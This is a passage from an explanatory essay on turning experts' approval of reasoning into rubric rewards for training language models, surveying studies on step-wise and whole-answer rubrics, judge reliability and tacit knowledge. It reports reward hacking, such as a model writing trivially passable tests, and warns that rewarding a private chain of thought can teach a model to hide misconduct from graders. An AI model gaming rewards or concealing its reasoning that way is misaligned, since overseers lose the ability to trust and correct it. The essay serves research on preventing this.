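# Turning experts' unwritten approval of reasoning into rubrics used as rewards

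## What it means to write down approval of reasoning

Rubric-based training teaches a language model, a program that generates text, to produce work that experts in a field would accept. People write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. A second language model checks which criteria each of the first model's answers meets. A formula turns the results into a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the first model to make high-reward answers more likely. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial from such rewards. Developers use it mainly in fields such as medicine, where often no program can determine whether an answer is good.

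Most of the difficulty is in writing the list of criteria, because experts can often tell good reasoning from bad at a glance but struggle to explain how they did it.

### Approval and correctness

In an invented case, a patient comes to hospital with chest pain caused by pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. A physician reads two written diagnoses, and both correctly name pericarditis. The first explains why the findings do not fit a heart attack, which can feel similar and can kill within hours. The second never mentions a heart attack. The physician accepts the first diagnosis and rejects the second because it did not consider that danger.

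Her verdict concerns approval, meaning an expert's judgment that a piece of reasoning is acceptable, whether or not its conclusion is correct. A careful doctor might reason well from a misleading test result and name the wrong disease, and a colleague could still approve of the reasoning. The physician objects to the careless diagnosis, even if it was correct, because someone who reasons that way will sooner or later send home another patient who is having a heart attack.

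The gap exists even in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label each step of model-written solutions to competition-style problems. A positive label meant that the step was correct and also reasonable, and labellers could mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion. Checking only the final answer, by contrast, gives full credit to a solution that arrives there by faulty reasoning. To measure what this costs, the researchers trained small scoring models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the kind of feedback. Models that received feedback on steps picked out correct solutions more often than models that received feedback on final answers. (A large model stood in for the human labellers in this comparison, because human labels were too expensive.)

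Approval also differs from correctness in when it is judged. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses "approval" to mean an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, made without looking at what the action led to. Its training method adds this estimate to any immediate reward the action earns and optimises the sum one step at a time. When approval depended on observed consequences, the exploits that the method was meant to prevent could return. The physician likewise judges each diagnosis on what the chart showed at the time, and news that the patient recovered should not change her verdict.

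### Knowing more than one can tell

The physician can say that the rejected diagnosis failed to consider a heart attack, but she can probably say less about how she knew that, of the many possible causes of chest pain, this was the alternative that mattered.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, studied this gap. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave the example of a cyclist who stays upright without being able to explain how. He later made the claim more general, saying that we can know more than we can tell. He added that people recognise one face among a million but usually cannot say by what features. Tacit knowledge is what a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words.

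Polanyi also explained why people cannot put everything they know into words. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, he describes a person moving a hand before their eyes. The image constantly changes colour, shape and size, yet the person sees one unchanging hand because perception combines many clues from the visual field, the eye muscles and the inner ear. The person attends to the hand and hardly notices the clues. Adults do this without effort, but only because they trained the ability early in life. Jha, in *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*, applies this account to medicine, arguing that a clinician integrates clues into a diagnosis much as anyone integrates features into a face, and that the process is never fully conscious. *Recognizing Tacit Knowledge in Medical Epistemology* (2006) goes further, arguing that all explicit medical knowledge rests on tacit knowledge gained through experience.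 It uses this argument to criticise the evidence-based medicine movement, which wants medical decisions to rest on certain kinds of quantitative research.

Polanyi's account suggests that people writing criteria will find it fairly easy to name a clue once someone has noticed it, but much harder to state how much it counts alongside all the others. Still, his best examples come from perception and bodily skill, whereas a written diagnosis is already explicit reasoning, and the physician can say a good deal about it. His argument does not settle how much of her approval she could put into writing, which is an empirical question.

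### From a verdict to a reward

Suppose the physician now tries to write down what she wanted. She lists four criteria, each a single statement that a diagnosis can meet or fail, and ranks them by importance.

| Criterion | Importance | In the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out the dangerous alternative | Essential | Explains why the findings do not fit a heart attack |
| Cites the finding that decides the case | Important | Points to the pattern on the heart tracing that suggests pericarditis |
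| States its uncertainty | Optional | Says how confident the diagnosis is |
| Contradicts nothing in the chart | Pitfall | Does not deny a fever that the nurse recorded |

Together the four form a rubric, a set of criteria, usually weighted, for judging a piece of work. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays and projects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives four properties that distinguish a rubric from an overall grade: it states its criteria in words, organises them, divides them into independent units, and lets different evaluators check each unit and reach the same result. The last two describe what a rubric should do more than what most rubrics do. The physician's original reaction, by contrast, was a holistic verdict, a judgement of the whole work made without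 a list of criteria.

The importance labels come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study that trained models on medical and scientific questions. Its pitfall criteria cover common or dangerous errors but are worded positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an answer gains credit by meeting them. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria and applies to only one question, which makes it an instance-specific rubric.

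In each round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question; Gunjal and colleagues had it write 16. Another language model, the judge, checks whether each answer meets each criterion. The verdicts combine into a single rubric score, with heavier criteria counting for more, and this score is the reward. The training algorithm then shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well, and the process repeats with new questions.

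The physician's four criteria don't measure whether the diagnosis is right. A developer who already knew the disease could test that with an automatic checker, a program that verifies correctness by matching an answer or running a test suite. In the chest-pain case, such a checker would give both diagnoses full marks. Gunjal and colleagues point out that training with an automatic checker is the simplest case of their method, in which the rubric has one criterion and a program checks it.

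### Why anyone writes approval down

Reinforcement learning with automatic checkers has worked well in mathematics and programming. Much expert work has no single correct answer to check against. A good answer to a patient, for example, has to be accurate, complete and safe, and can take many forms. The usual workaround is to have people choose between pairs of answers and train a scoring model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Gunjal and colleagues object that these models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features such as length and formatting.

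Experts can't practically read every answer themselves because there are too many. One pass through the 20,000 medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues assembled, at 16 answers each, yields 320,000 answers. If an expert writes criteria once for each question, a judge can apply them to any number of answers. Writing the criteria still takes a lot of expert work. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in the HealthBench test. Gunjal and colleagues found so few expert-written rubrics in medicine and science that they had language models write most of theirs from reference answers.

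Another motive comes from AI safety research. *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, argues for supervising how a system reaches its results rather than the results themselves. Many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, produce no outcome in time to learn from. Where outcomes are measurable, a capable enough system may learn to make the measurement look good without achieving the intended outcome. Lightman and colleagues likewise argue that feedback on steps is safer because it rewards a line of reasoning that people endorse. However, their evidence comes from mathematics, and they used the feedback only to train the scoring model. They did not then use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

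Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Under their approval-based method, it earned less of the measured reward but did much better on high-quality held-out tests. They also suggest that an AI applying written principles could supply the approval, which is close to using a rubric and a judge. But they do not recommend the method for today's systems, since it may reduce performance, and it gives no protection when a single bad action is enough to win approval. When a rubric supplies the approval, people endorse the reasoning only to the extent that the criteria and the judge reproduce what they would have approved.

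### History

The method has a short history. Ought published its argument in April 2022; *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the underlying idea mainly to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmful answers with about ten written principles, which a language model applied when comparing pairs of answers. They wanted to supervise models with less human labour and to state the goals of training in a form people could read. Human labels on reasoning itself became available in large numbers in 2023, when Lightman and colleagues released about 800,000 labels on the steps of mathematical solutions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, thought that principles such as choosing the less harmful answer left too much to the model's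 discretion. They broke a safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as that a refusal contains a short apology, and used a language model's judgements of these propositions directly in the reward. From 2025, Gunjal and colleagues, among others, extended rubric rewards to expert reasoning, with separate criteria for each question. In the newest systems that Chen and colleagues describe, models generate and revise their own criteria during training, but the survey reports serious problems with the quality of those criteria.

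### Where meaning can be lost

Part of what the physician meant can be lost at each of three steps: when she puts her judgement into words, when the judge applies those words to reach verdicts, and when the policy learns from those verdicts.

When she writes down her judgement, her rubric records the danger she noticed but not the experience that made her notice it. If someone reuses that rubric, which names a heart attack, for a patient whose history points to a torn aorta, a diagnosis can earn full marks for ruling out the wrong danger. Gunjal and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied one fixed list of generic criteria to every question. Their policy did worse than with instance-specific rubrics, which they attribute to the generic criteria missing what each question required. Instructions to people can fail in the same way. Some of the annotators who ranked answers about self-harm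 for Mu and colleagues favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers cite this as an example of what happens when instructions are not specific enough.

A judge then has to apply the written criterion, and two judges can read it differently. If a diagnosis must rule out the dangerous alternative, one judge may accept "a heart attack seems unlikely" while another requires a reason. Mu and colleagues measured how often language models of four sizes agreed with the researchers' own labels on yes-or-no propositions about 518 answers. On the same propositions, the largest model agreed 93.6% of the time on average and the smallest 43.8%. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that rubrics are ordinary natural-language texts, so ambiguity, wording and even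 layout can change the scores.

The remaining loss occurs in training. If the judge gives a high score to one stock sentence dismissing a heart attack, the policy might learn to put that sentence into every diagnosis, even when the patient is having a heart attack. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between what designers intend and what they reward, and expect it to worsen as training gets better at finding high rewards. Shan and Shao describe reward hacking with rubrics as overfitting, in which the policy fits the wording of the criteria and drifts from the quality they were meant to represent.

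Doing one of these translations well is weak evidence that the others were done well. For example, a judge could apply all four criteria exactly as the physician would, even if the criteria omit whatever made her uneasy about the rejected diagnosis.

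## Deciding which reasoning the rubric judges

Before anyone writes criteria, the developer has to decide which text the judge will read. Given the case of the patient with chest pain, many current models first generate a chain of thought, which users often do not see. They then write the physician an argument that leads in steps to a conclusion, "pericarditis". A rubric could apply to the conclusion, the whole argument, its separate steps or the chain of thought.

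Judging only the conclusion takes little work and leaves little to dispute, but it would pass the careless diagnosis. Judging the whole argument covers what the physician read and rejected, although a model can write a persuasive argument for a conclusion it reached some other way. Judging separate steps lets training distinguish good from bad reasoning within one answer, but someone must decide where each step begins and ends. The private chain of thought is probably the closest record of how the model reached its conclusion, but rewarding it creates an incentive to make it look better to the judge.

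Chen and colleagues distinguish output-level rubrics, which apply to the finished response, from process-level rubrics, which apply to intermediate steps. They say people use process-level rubrics mainly to catch correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

### What a correct answer leaves open

Mathematics is a good subject for measuring how often flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer, because developers know the answers and a reader can check every line. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They collected 680 of its solutions to 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, drafted a list of the ways flawed solutions had reached the right answer, and four PhD students checked the solutions and helped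 refine the list.

They settled on six types of flaw. In the simplest example, a solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which happens to be right. Other solvers test three cases and state a general rule, or divide by x without checking that x is not zero. In a miracle step, the correct expression appears with no derivation after confused or invalid working. One problem asked for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, wrote down the correct pair without explanation, checked it only for n = 1 and declared it the only solution. In a medical version, the model might list symptoms that fit either disease and then diagnose pericarditis.

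To find out how a model can give an answer it cannot derive, Mang and colleagues made it give final answers without any working and checked its 64 most likely candidates. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. The share was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for those on which it had made other types of flaw. Lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation, since the answers could be any whole number up to 999 and, on one benchmark, could also be algebraic expressions. The researchers suspect that the model remembered many of the answers from its original training data, though they say their evidence is only correlational. If they are right, rewarding the final answer makes the problem worse, because recalled answers get the same reward as derived ones.

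Larger models made the same kinds of error. The team picked 32 problems on which every correct answer from the small model had been unsound, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Human readers found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the problems were selected this way, these figures are weak evidence of the rate on ordinary problems. The readers also found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they sometimes could not tell whether the reasoning was sound, which may have inflated its count. A judge of written arguments faces the same difficulty, because it can only give credit for reasoning that is written down.

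### Marking the whole argument

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward with a score for the entire written solution. Gemini wrote a rubric for each problem, following instructions modelled on the marking of proofs. The sample rubric, for a proof that four given points form a square, gives 1 point for stating what the student has to show and how, 6 for calculating and verifying the necessary properties, and 3 for drawing the conclusion from them. A student who shows only that the four sides are equal loses marks, because a rhombus has four equal sides too. This criterion tests whether the established facts are enough to prove the conclusion, which no check of the final answer can measure.

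The instructions also required each rubric to accept any valid method and to name observable actions, such as writing the distance formula correctly. They banned words like "rigor" and "clear thinking". Naming specific actions conflicts somewhat with accepting any valid method, because the more exactly a criterion describes an action, the more it tends to assume a particular method. The sample rubric lists alternatives to reduce this conflict, such as perpendicular sides or perpendicular diagonals.

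Gemini then marked a large set of solutions out of 10, and the team trained a small model to reproduce those marks and act as the judge. They tested the resulting policy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. They allowed 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt had both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The policy trained on final answers solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained on rubric scores solved 62.6%. Across the benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Slips that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

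These results call for caution because Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks and verified the final solutions. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones on 859 solutions that had correct answers. Gemini missed only 9 of the 304 that people considered flawed, but people had accepted about a quarter of the solutions it flagged (93 of 388). It was about equally harsh on both policies, so the comparison between them probably holds, but the true share of sound solutions is likely higher than measured for each.

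The fall in miracle steps covers only flaws that the rubrics could detect. The count excluded solutions to which Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected them. In a separate test, 17.6% of the solutions that the trained judge scored 10 out of 10 were unsound. The team also did not test Gemini as a judge without rubrics because they considered it too expensive, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the written criteria and how much from using a stronger model as the judge.

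### Attaching verdicts to steps

When a whole argument gets a single score, training reinforces the bad steps of a high-scoring answer along with the good ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, another small open model. Half of the solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of the steps in these solutions were wrong. In solutions with an incorrect final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers told the judge to assume that all earlier steps were right, so a step that followed correctly from an earlier mistake counted as correct.

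Xie and colleagues raise two further objections to whole-response scores like those Gunjal and colleagues used. Adding up the verdicts discards information about which kinds of criteria an answer met and where. A policy can also raise its score through visible effort, such as repeatedly rechecking its work, without getting closer to the answer.

Their own rubrics contain three types of item:

- SUGGEST items describe steps that a standard solution needs.
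- PITFALL items describe known mistakes.
- BONUS items describe especially clever or efficient moves that a solution can do without.

In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the policy must find xy + 1/(xy). The SUGGEST items are multiplying the two equations, expanding the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtracting 2 from 12 to get 10. The PITFALL item is losing the 2 in the expansion, and the BONUS item is reaching the result without solving for x or y. A PITFALL item reduces the reward when the policy makes the mistake, unlike the positively worded pitfall criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics.

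To produce the items, GPT-5 solved each problem several times, and the researchers sorted its attempts by whether the final answer was correct. GPT-5 then received both groups, together with the true answer, and wrote at most eight items describing how the correct attempts differed from the incorrect ones. This produced rubrics for about 16,000 problems. The criteria have the advantage of being based on real mistakes, but these were GPT-5's mistakes, and a smaller policy may make different ones.

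A solution that reaches the right answer through a miracle step goes into the correct group and helps to define good reasoning, a weakness in the sorting that follows from the previous study. SUGGEST items also follow the standard solution path, so a valid but unusual proof may not meet them. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may favour the ways GPT-5 tends to solve problems.

During training, the policy writes each solution under numbered step headings. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-20B, marks whether the solution satisfies each rubric item and which step the item concerns. The SUGGEST items together are worth 0.8, the BONUS items 1.0 and the PITFALL items −1.0. In the example above, each of the three SUGGEST items therefore adds about 0.27 to the step where the policy satisfies it, and losing the 2 subtracts a full point from the step where it happens.

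The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and the method compares each step with the steps of the same number in the other solutions:

adjustment = (score of this step − average score for this step number) ÷ standard deviation of those scores

If all eight solutions expand the product correctly in step 2, the adjustment is zero and the policy learns nothing from that step. If one solution drops the 2, only the text of its second step receives a negative adjustment for that mistake. The policy also receives a separately computed reward for the correct final answer. The comparison works best when step 2 does the same job in every solution. If one solution has an extra opening step, the formula compares its second step with steps that do something else.

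The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen3 on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| Reward for final answers (DAPO, a standard method) | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| One rubric score for the whole response | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Step-wise rubric rewards | 72.53 | 75.81 |

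The two rubric methods used identical rubrics and the same judge, so the difference between them comes from how they used the verdicts to train the policy. Further tests on the smaller model support this. Training with only SUGGEST, only PITFALL or only BONUS items gave averages between 70.89 and 71.97, a little below the 72.53 for all three together. Without the step headings, accuracy fell to 67.85, about the same as training on final answers. Without the comparison across solutions, it fell to 56.76, and the policy began to write everything as a single step.

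The evidence that the reasoning itself improved is weaker, because it comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025, too few to support a strong conclusion. The step-wise policy answered 14 correctly, and the judge found no wrong step in any of those answers. The whole-response policy answered 12 correctly, and the judge found no wrong step in 10 of them.

Xie and colleagues also counted solutions that kept restarting, repeating or correcting themselves, and found 48.1% under the whole-response policy and 26.5% under the step-wise policy. They blame the whole-response reward for this looping, but the starting model already looped in 56.8% of its solutions by the same measure. The number of self-correcting phrases supports their explanation better. It rose from 0.9 per solution in the starting model to 25.4 under whole-response rewards and 14.8 under step-wise rewards.

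Step-wise rewards also require the judge to identify which step each rubric item concerns. Two of the researchers checked 664 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with it 89.3% of the time on whether a solution satisfied an item, but only 80.7% of the time on which step the item concerned. When the judge assigns an item to a step, the reward or penalty would therefore go to a different step from the one a person would have chosen about one time in five.

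Omissions are a harder problem when the method is used outside mathematics. The careless diagnosis left out the heart attack, and no single sentence contains that mistake. Under Xie and colleagues' scheme, an unmet SUGGEST item scores zero, and the judge can record that no step is relevant to it, so the omission may not reduce the policy's reward. In mathematics, leaving out a necessary step often leads to a wrong answer, which the other part of the reward catches. But the careless diagnosis has the right answer, so a verdict on the whole argument seems better suited to its mistake.

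### Whether a wrong answer cancels the credit

Under step-wise rewards, a good step can earn credit in a solution that ends badly. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for good steps in such solutions. The researchers trained models to answer questions by combining facts scattered through about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents. They built each question from a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles, so they knew which people, places and works a proper solution should pass through. The rubric score is the share of their names that appears in the response.

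A wrong answer gets no reward, whatever names it contains. A correct answer gets 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how its share of names compares with the highest share among the eight responses to that question. The bonus is meant to separate correct answers reached by following the chain from those reached by luck. In the researchers' example, a model correctly answers "Moroccan-Swedish" after citing the wrong song.

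Lin and colleagues rewarded names only when the answer was correct because they feared that the policy would otherwise learn to list every name it saw in the documents. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this gave an average score of 59.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for rewarding names in every response and 53.7 for rewarding only the final answer. The rubric helped less on two other models, adding 0.9 and 1.4 points over the final-answer reward.

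This caution makes sense for a criterion that a model can satisfy without reasoning. It is less clearly needed when the criterion requires an explanation of why the findings do not fit a heart attack, which is harder to fake. Cancelling the credit also departs from experts' approval, since experts can approve of sound reasoning even when its conclusion is wrong. The rule works only where developers already know the correct answer.

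### The private chain of thought

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning advising that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A model rewarded for how its private reasoning looks can learn to leave out whatever a grader would mark down, including signs of misconduct that people need to see. OpenAI expects to revise the guidelines as it learns more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also measures, both during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

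The opposing worry is that reasoning will stay poor if nobody judges it. *Genesis* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, argues that training on final answers alone easily produces chains of thought inconsistent with the answer. In its method, a judge scores the steps on whether they follow from earlier steps and from the image, match a reference chain, and form a coherent whole. The final answer still carries the most weight. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat 8-billion-parameter models on several tasks, but it had also trained on a new set of synthetic images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of judging the reasoning. The miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found are better evidence for the worry, because they came from a policy rewarded only for its answers.

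When a model has a separate private stage, a developer can take both concerns seriously by showing the judge only the written argument. The private reasoning would still come under some pressure to improve. Common training methods apply the reward to all the text a model generates before and during its answer, so thoughts that tend to precede well-argued diagnoses should become more frequent. Neither Mang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tested whether this indirect pressure is enough, because their models wrote out all their reasoning in the answer. For such models, a rubric for the steps also applies to the chain of thought, so it may improve the steps while making them a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

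Leaving the private working unjudged is also a problem for the physician, because she may approve an argument that the model composed after settling on pericarditis for some other reason. She can still check the argument against the chart to decide whether to act on this diagnosis. But to predict how the model will treat the next patient with chest pain, she needs the argument to reflect how the model reaches its conclusions, and she can't learn whether it does from a rubric that covers only the written text.

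## Getting the criteria from experts

After choosing which text the judge will read, a developer needs criteria for judging it. The physician is the obvious person to ask, and developers have four main ways of asking her.

| Procedure | What the expert does | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | Lists what a good answer must do | Hours of skilled work on every question | Omits what the expert takes for granted |
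| Explaining a contrast | Says why one answer is better than another | Finding instructive answers and discussing them | Covers only the differences those answers contain |
| Inference from verdicts | Approves or rejects many answers without giving reasons | Many verdicts, plus the analysis | Mistakes a feature that accompanies good reasoning for the expert's real reason |
| Correcting a draft | Edits criteria that a language model proposed | Close reading, but less writing | Keeps the expert's attention on what the draft already contains |

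### Direct writing

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models respond in medical conversations, gives an idea of how much work it takes to write criteria. Its 262 physicians wrote about 185 each, which averages about ten per conversation. A criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, calls this work tedious and cognitively demanding even for an expert, because the writer has to weigh many aspects of an answer and decide how finely to divide them.

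Physicians also graded responses for HealthBench, so it is possible to measure how far they agreed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 of them. Each verdict records whether one response met one of 34 "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were positive, two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. (HealthBench's own report puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, which must rest on a different calculation.)

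The particular case or noise accounted for 81.8% of the variation in physicians' verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences in physicians' strictness for only 2.4%. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Fuller case descriptions might therefore help, but only a little, because these gaps explained about 3% of the variation. The analysis did not measure how far physicians would agree on the tens of thousands of criteria that are each written for a single conversation.

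*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate review. PRBench is a Scale AI test of legal and financial reasoning, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Of the 182 professionals who built it, those in law had law degrees, and those in finance had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. Each wrote questions based on real work and gave each question 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from −10 to 10. Every criterion had to be correct, test one thing, include all the information needed to apply it, and be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. Together, a question's criteria had to cover a perfect answer without counting anything twice.

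A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked it against the writing rules. Experts who had not written the tasks then marked each criterion as justified or not, and accepted 93.9% of them. However, when two experts used the criteria to grade answers to 101 tasks, their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Experts can evidently accept a criterion and still apply it differently. The 93.9% also doesn't show whether any criteria were missing, because the experts marked only those already written, although the second expert could have added missing ones while editing.

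How many criteria a rubric needs depends partly on what its writers think it should cover. In a pilot for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, physicians found that short rubrics missed the core of a case and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, about three times the HealthBench average.

Some teams divide the work to catch errors. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two advisers set the scope and principles, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence behind them, and two more settled disputes. This process should catch claims that the evidence does not support. It is less likely to catch omissions that come from shared training, since clinicians may all leave out something they all take for granted.

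### Explaining a contrast

An expert who cannot list everything that makes a diagnosis good may still be able to say what is wrong with a particular diagnosis. The physician's rubric began this way, with two diagnoses that named the same disease, only one of which she could accept.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) builds its criteria from the contrast between an expert's reasoning and the wrong answer a model is likely to give. The benchmark tests whether models recognise what kind of problem a workplace situation poses. For each task, notes record how an expert would reason, the one insight that separates a correct analysis from a plausible wrong one, and where the usual wrong answer fails. In one task, a short seller, an investor who profits if a share price falls, has attacked a company. Models draft a detailed factual rebuttal, which is what the short seller wants, because the short seller has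 already prepared a reply. Practitioners with experience of similar situations reviewed the notes. The essential criteria test whether an answer avoids the predicted mistake.

The best of 16 models met all the essential criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Models that failed them still met about half of the other criteria, so a rubric that didn't distinguish the two kinds would have given considerable credit to polished work on the wrong problem. However, the essential criteria cover only mistakes that somebody predicted.

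Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used experts' explanations to build a reward for training. The researchers work at Vanguard, an investment company, and their policy rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2, according to whether the documents found with each one answered the question, and explained why. The sample deliberately mixed successes with failures, and real rewrites with mere copies of the question. The explanations kept returning to four matters, which became the criteria:

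- The rewrite preserves what the user wanted to know (weight 0.35).
- It keeps the important names, numbers and dates (0.25).
- It adds terms that narrow the search (0.25).
- It is a clean, single-line query (0.15).

A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The rubric score is the sum of each criterion's weight multiplied by half its score, so a rewrite that earns 2, 2, 1 and 2 gets 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.875. The reward combines the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found passages containing the known answer.

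The researchers trained a small model on about 79,000 questions. With the best-performing blend, the search put a document containing the answer among its top three results for 74.0% of test questions. This fell to 71.9% both when the policy trained on the automatic measure alone and when the search used the original question. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher under the rubric.

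About 100 explained grades helped guide training on 79,000 questions, which is a good use of scarce expert time. But the case for using experts is weaker than the case for the rubric. The researchers wanted experts because good financial searches depend on regulation and a company's own terminology, yet they tested the method on a public collection of general questions. They also did not compare the experts' rubric with one written by a non-specialist, who might have thought of all four criteria. Before training, they checked the judge's scores against experts' grades, but those grades came from the same sample of rewrites that had produced the criteria.

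### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Writing criteria directly and explaining a contrast both require experts to know their own reasons. But Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they offer one that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position, and almost all denied that position had played a part.

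The physician could make a similar mistake. She was trained to respect clinical guidelines, so she may credit a guideline for her verdict just because guidelines are supposed to matter. The comparison is limited, though, because the shoppers had no real reason to find in the stockings, whereas a diagnosis contains explicit arguments that the physician has studied for years.

Psychologists can compare a person's stated reasons with the pattern of their judgements. In a method called policy capturing, a professional judges many cases in which the pieces of information, called cues, vary. The researcher then fits a weighted sum to the judgements:

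judgement = constant + (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + … + error

A large weight means the judgement changes a lot when the cue does. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the plan for one such study, notes that the model can predict a physician's judgements accurately without showing what the physician was thinking.

Weighted sums often fit experts' judgments closely. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish general practitioners, they accounted on average for 78% of the variation in each doctor's ratings of how severe a patient's back pain was, and 71% for ratings of the risk of future disability. Mobility and current pain counted for more in judging severity, while the patient's motivation counted for more in judging future risk. A developer who wants to capture approval of reasoning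 should therefore ask the physician whether the reasoning is acceptable, since asking whether the diagnosis is right may produce different weights.

In a 1971 review of research on judgment, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people overestimated how much they relied on minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. An expert who made the same errors would write a rubric with too many criteria and spread the weight too evenly among them.

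Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University how important eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, were to them in a research idea, then had them rate ideas on each quality and overall. The researchers' stated weights, applied to their own ratings of the eight qualities, strongly predicted their overall ratings. But this was an easy test, because people who like an idea may rate it highly on everything, and then almost any positive weights would predict the overall rating.

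### Inferring criteria from verdicts

If a physician's stated reasons are doubtful, a developer can collect her verdicts and work out what they have in common. In an invented example, she reads 40 written diagnoses, approves 22, and says her decisions depended on whether each diagnosis cited a guideline. An analyst then counts her approvals.

| Feature of the diagnosis | Approved when present | Approved when absent | Difference |
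|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the dangerous alternative | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 70 points |
| Cites a guideline | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 points |

Her verdicts follow the dangerous alternative much more closely than the guideline. The guideline makes a difference of only two approvals, which could easily be chance. If the developer had taken her word, the heaviest criterion in the rubric would barely separate the diagnoses she approves from those she rejects.

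But the counts do not prove that she is wrong about guidelines, because they cover each of the two features separately. The following breakdown is consistent with every number above.

| | Guideline cited | No guideline cited |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative considered | 8 of 8 approved | 10 of 12 approved |
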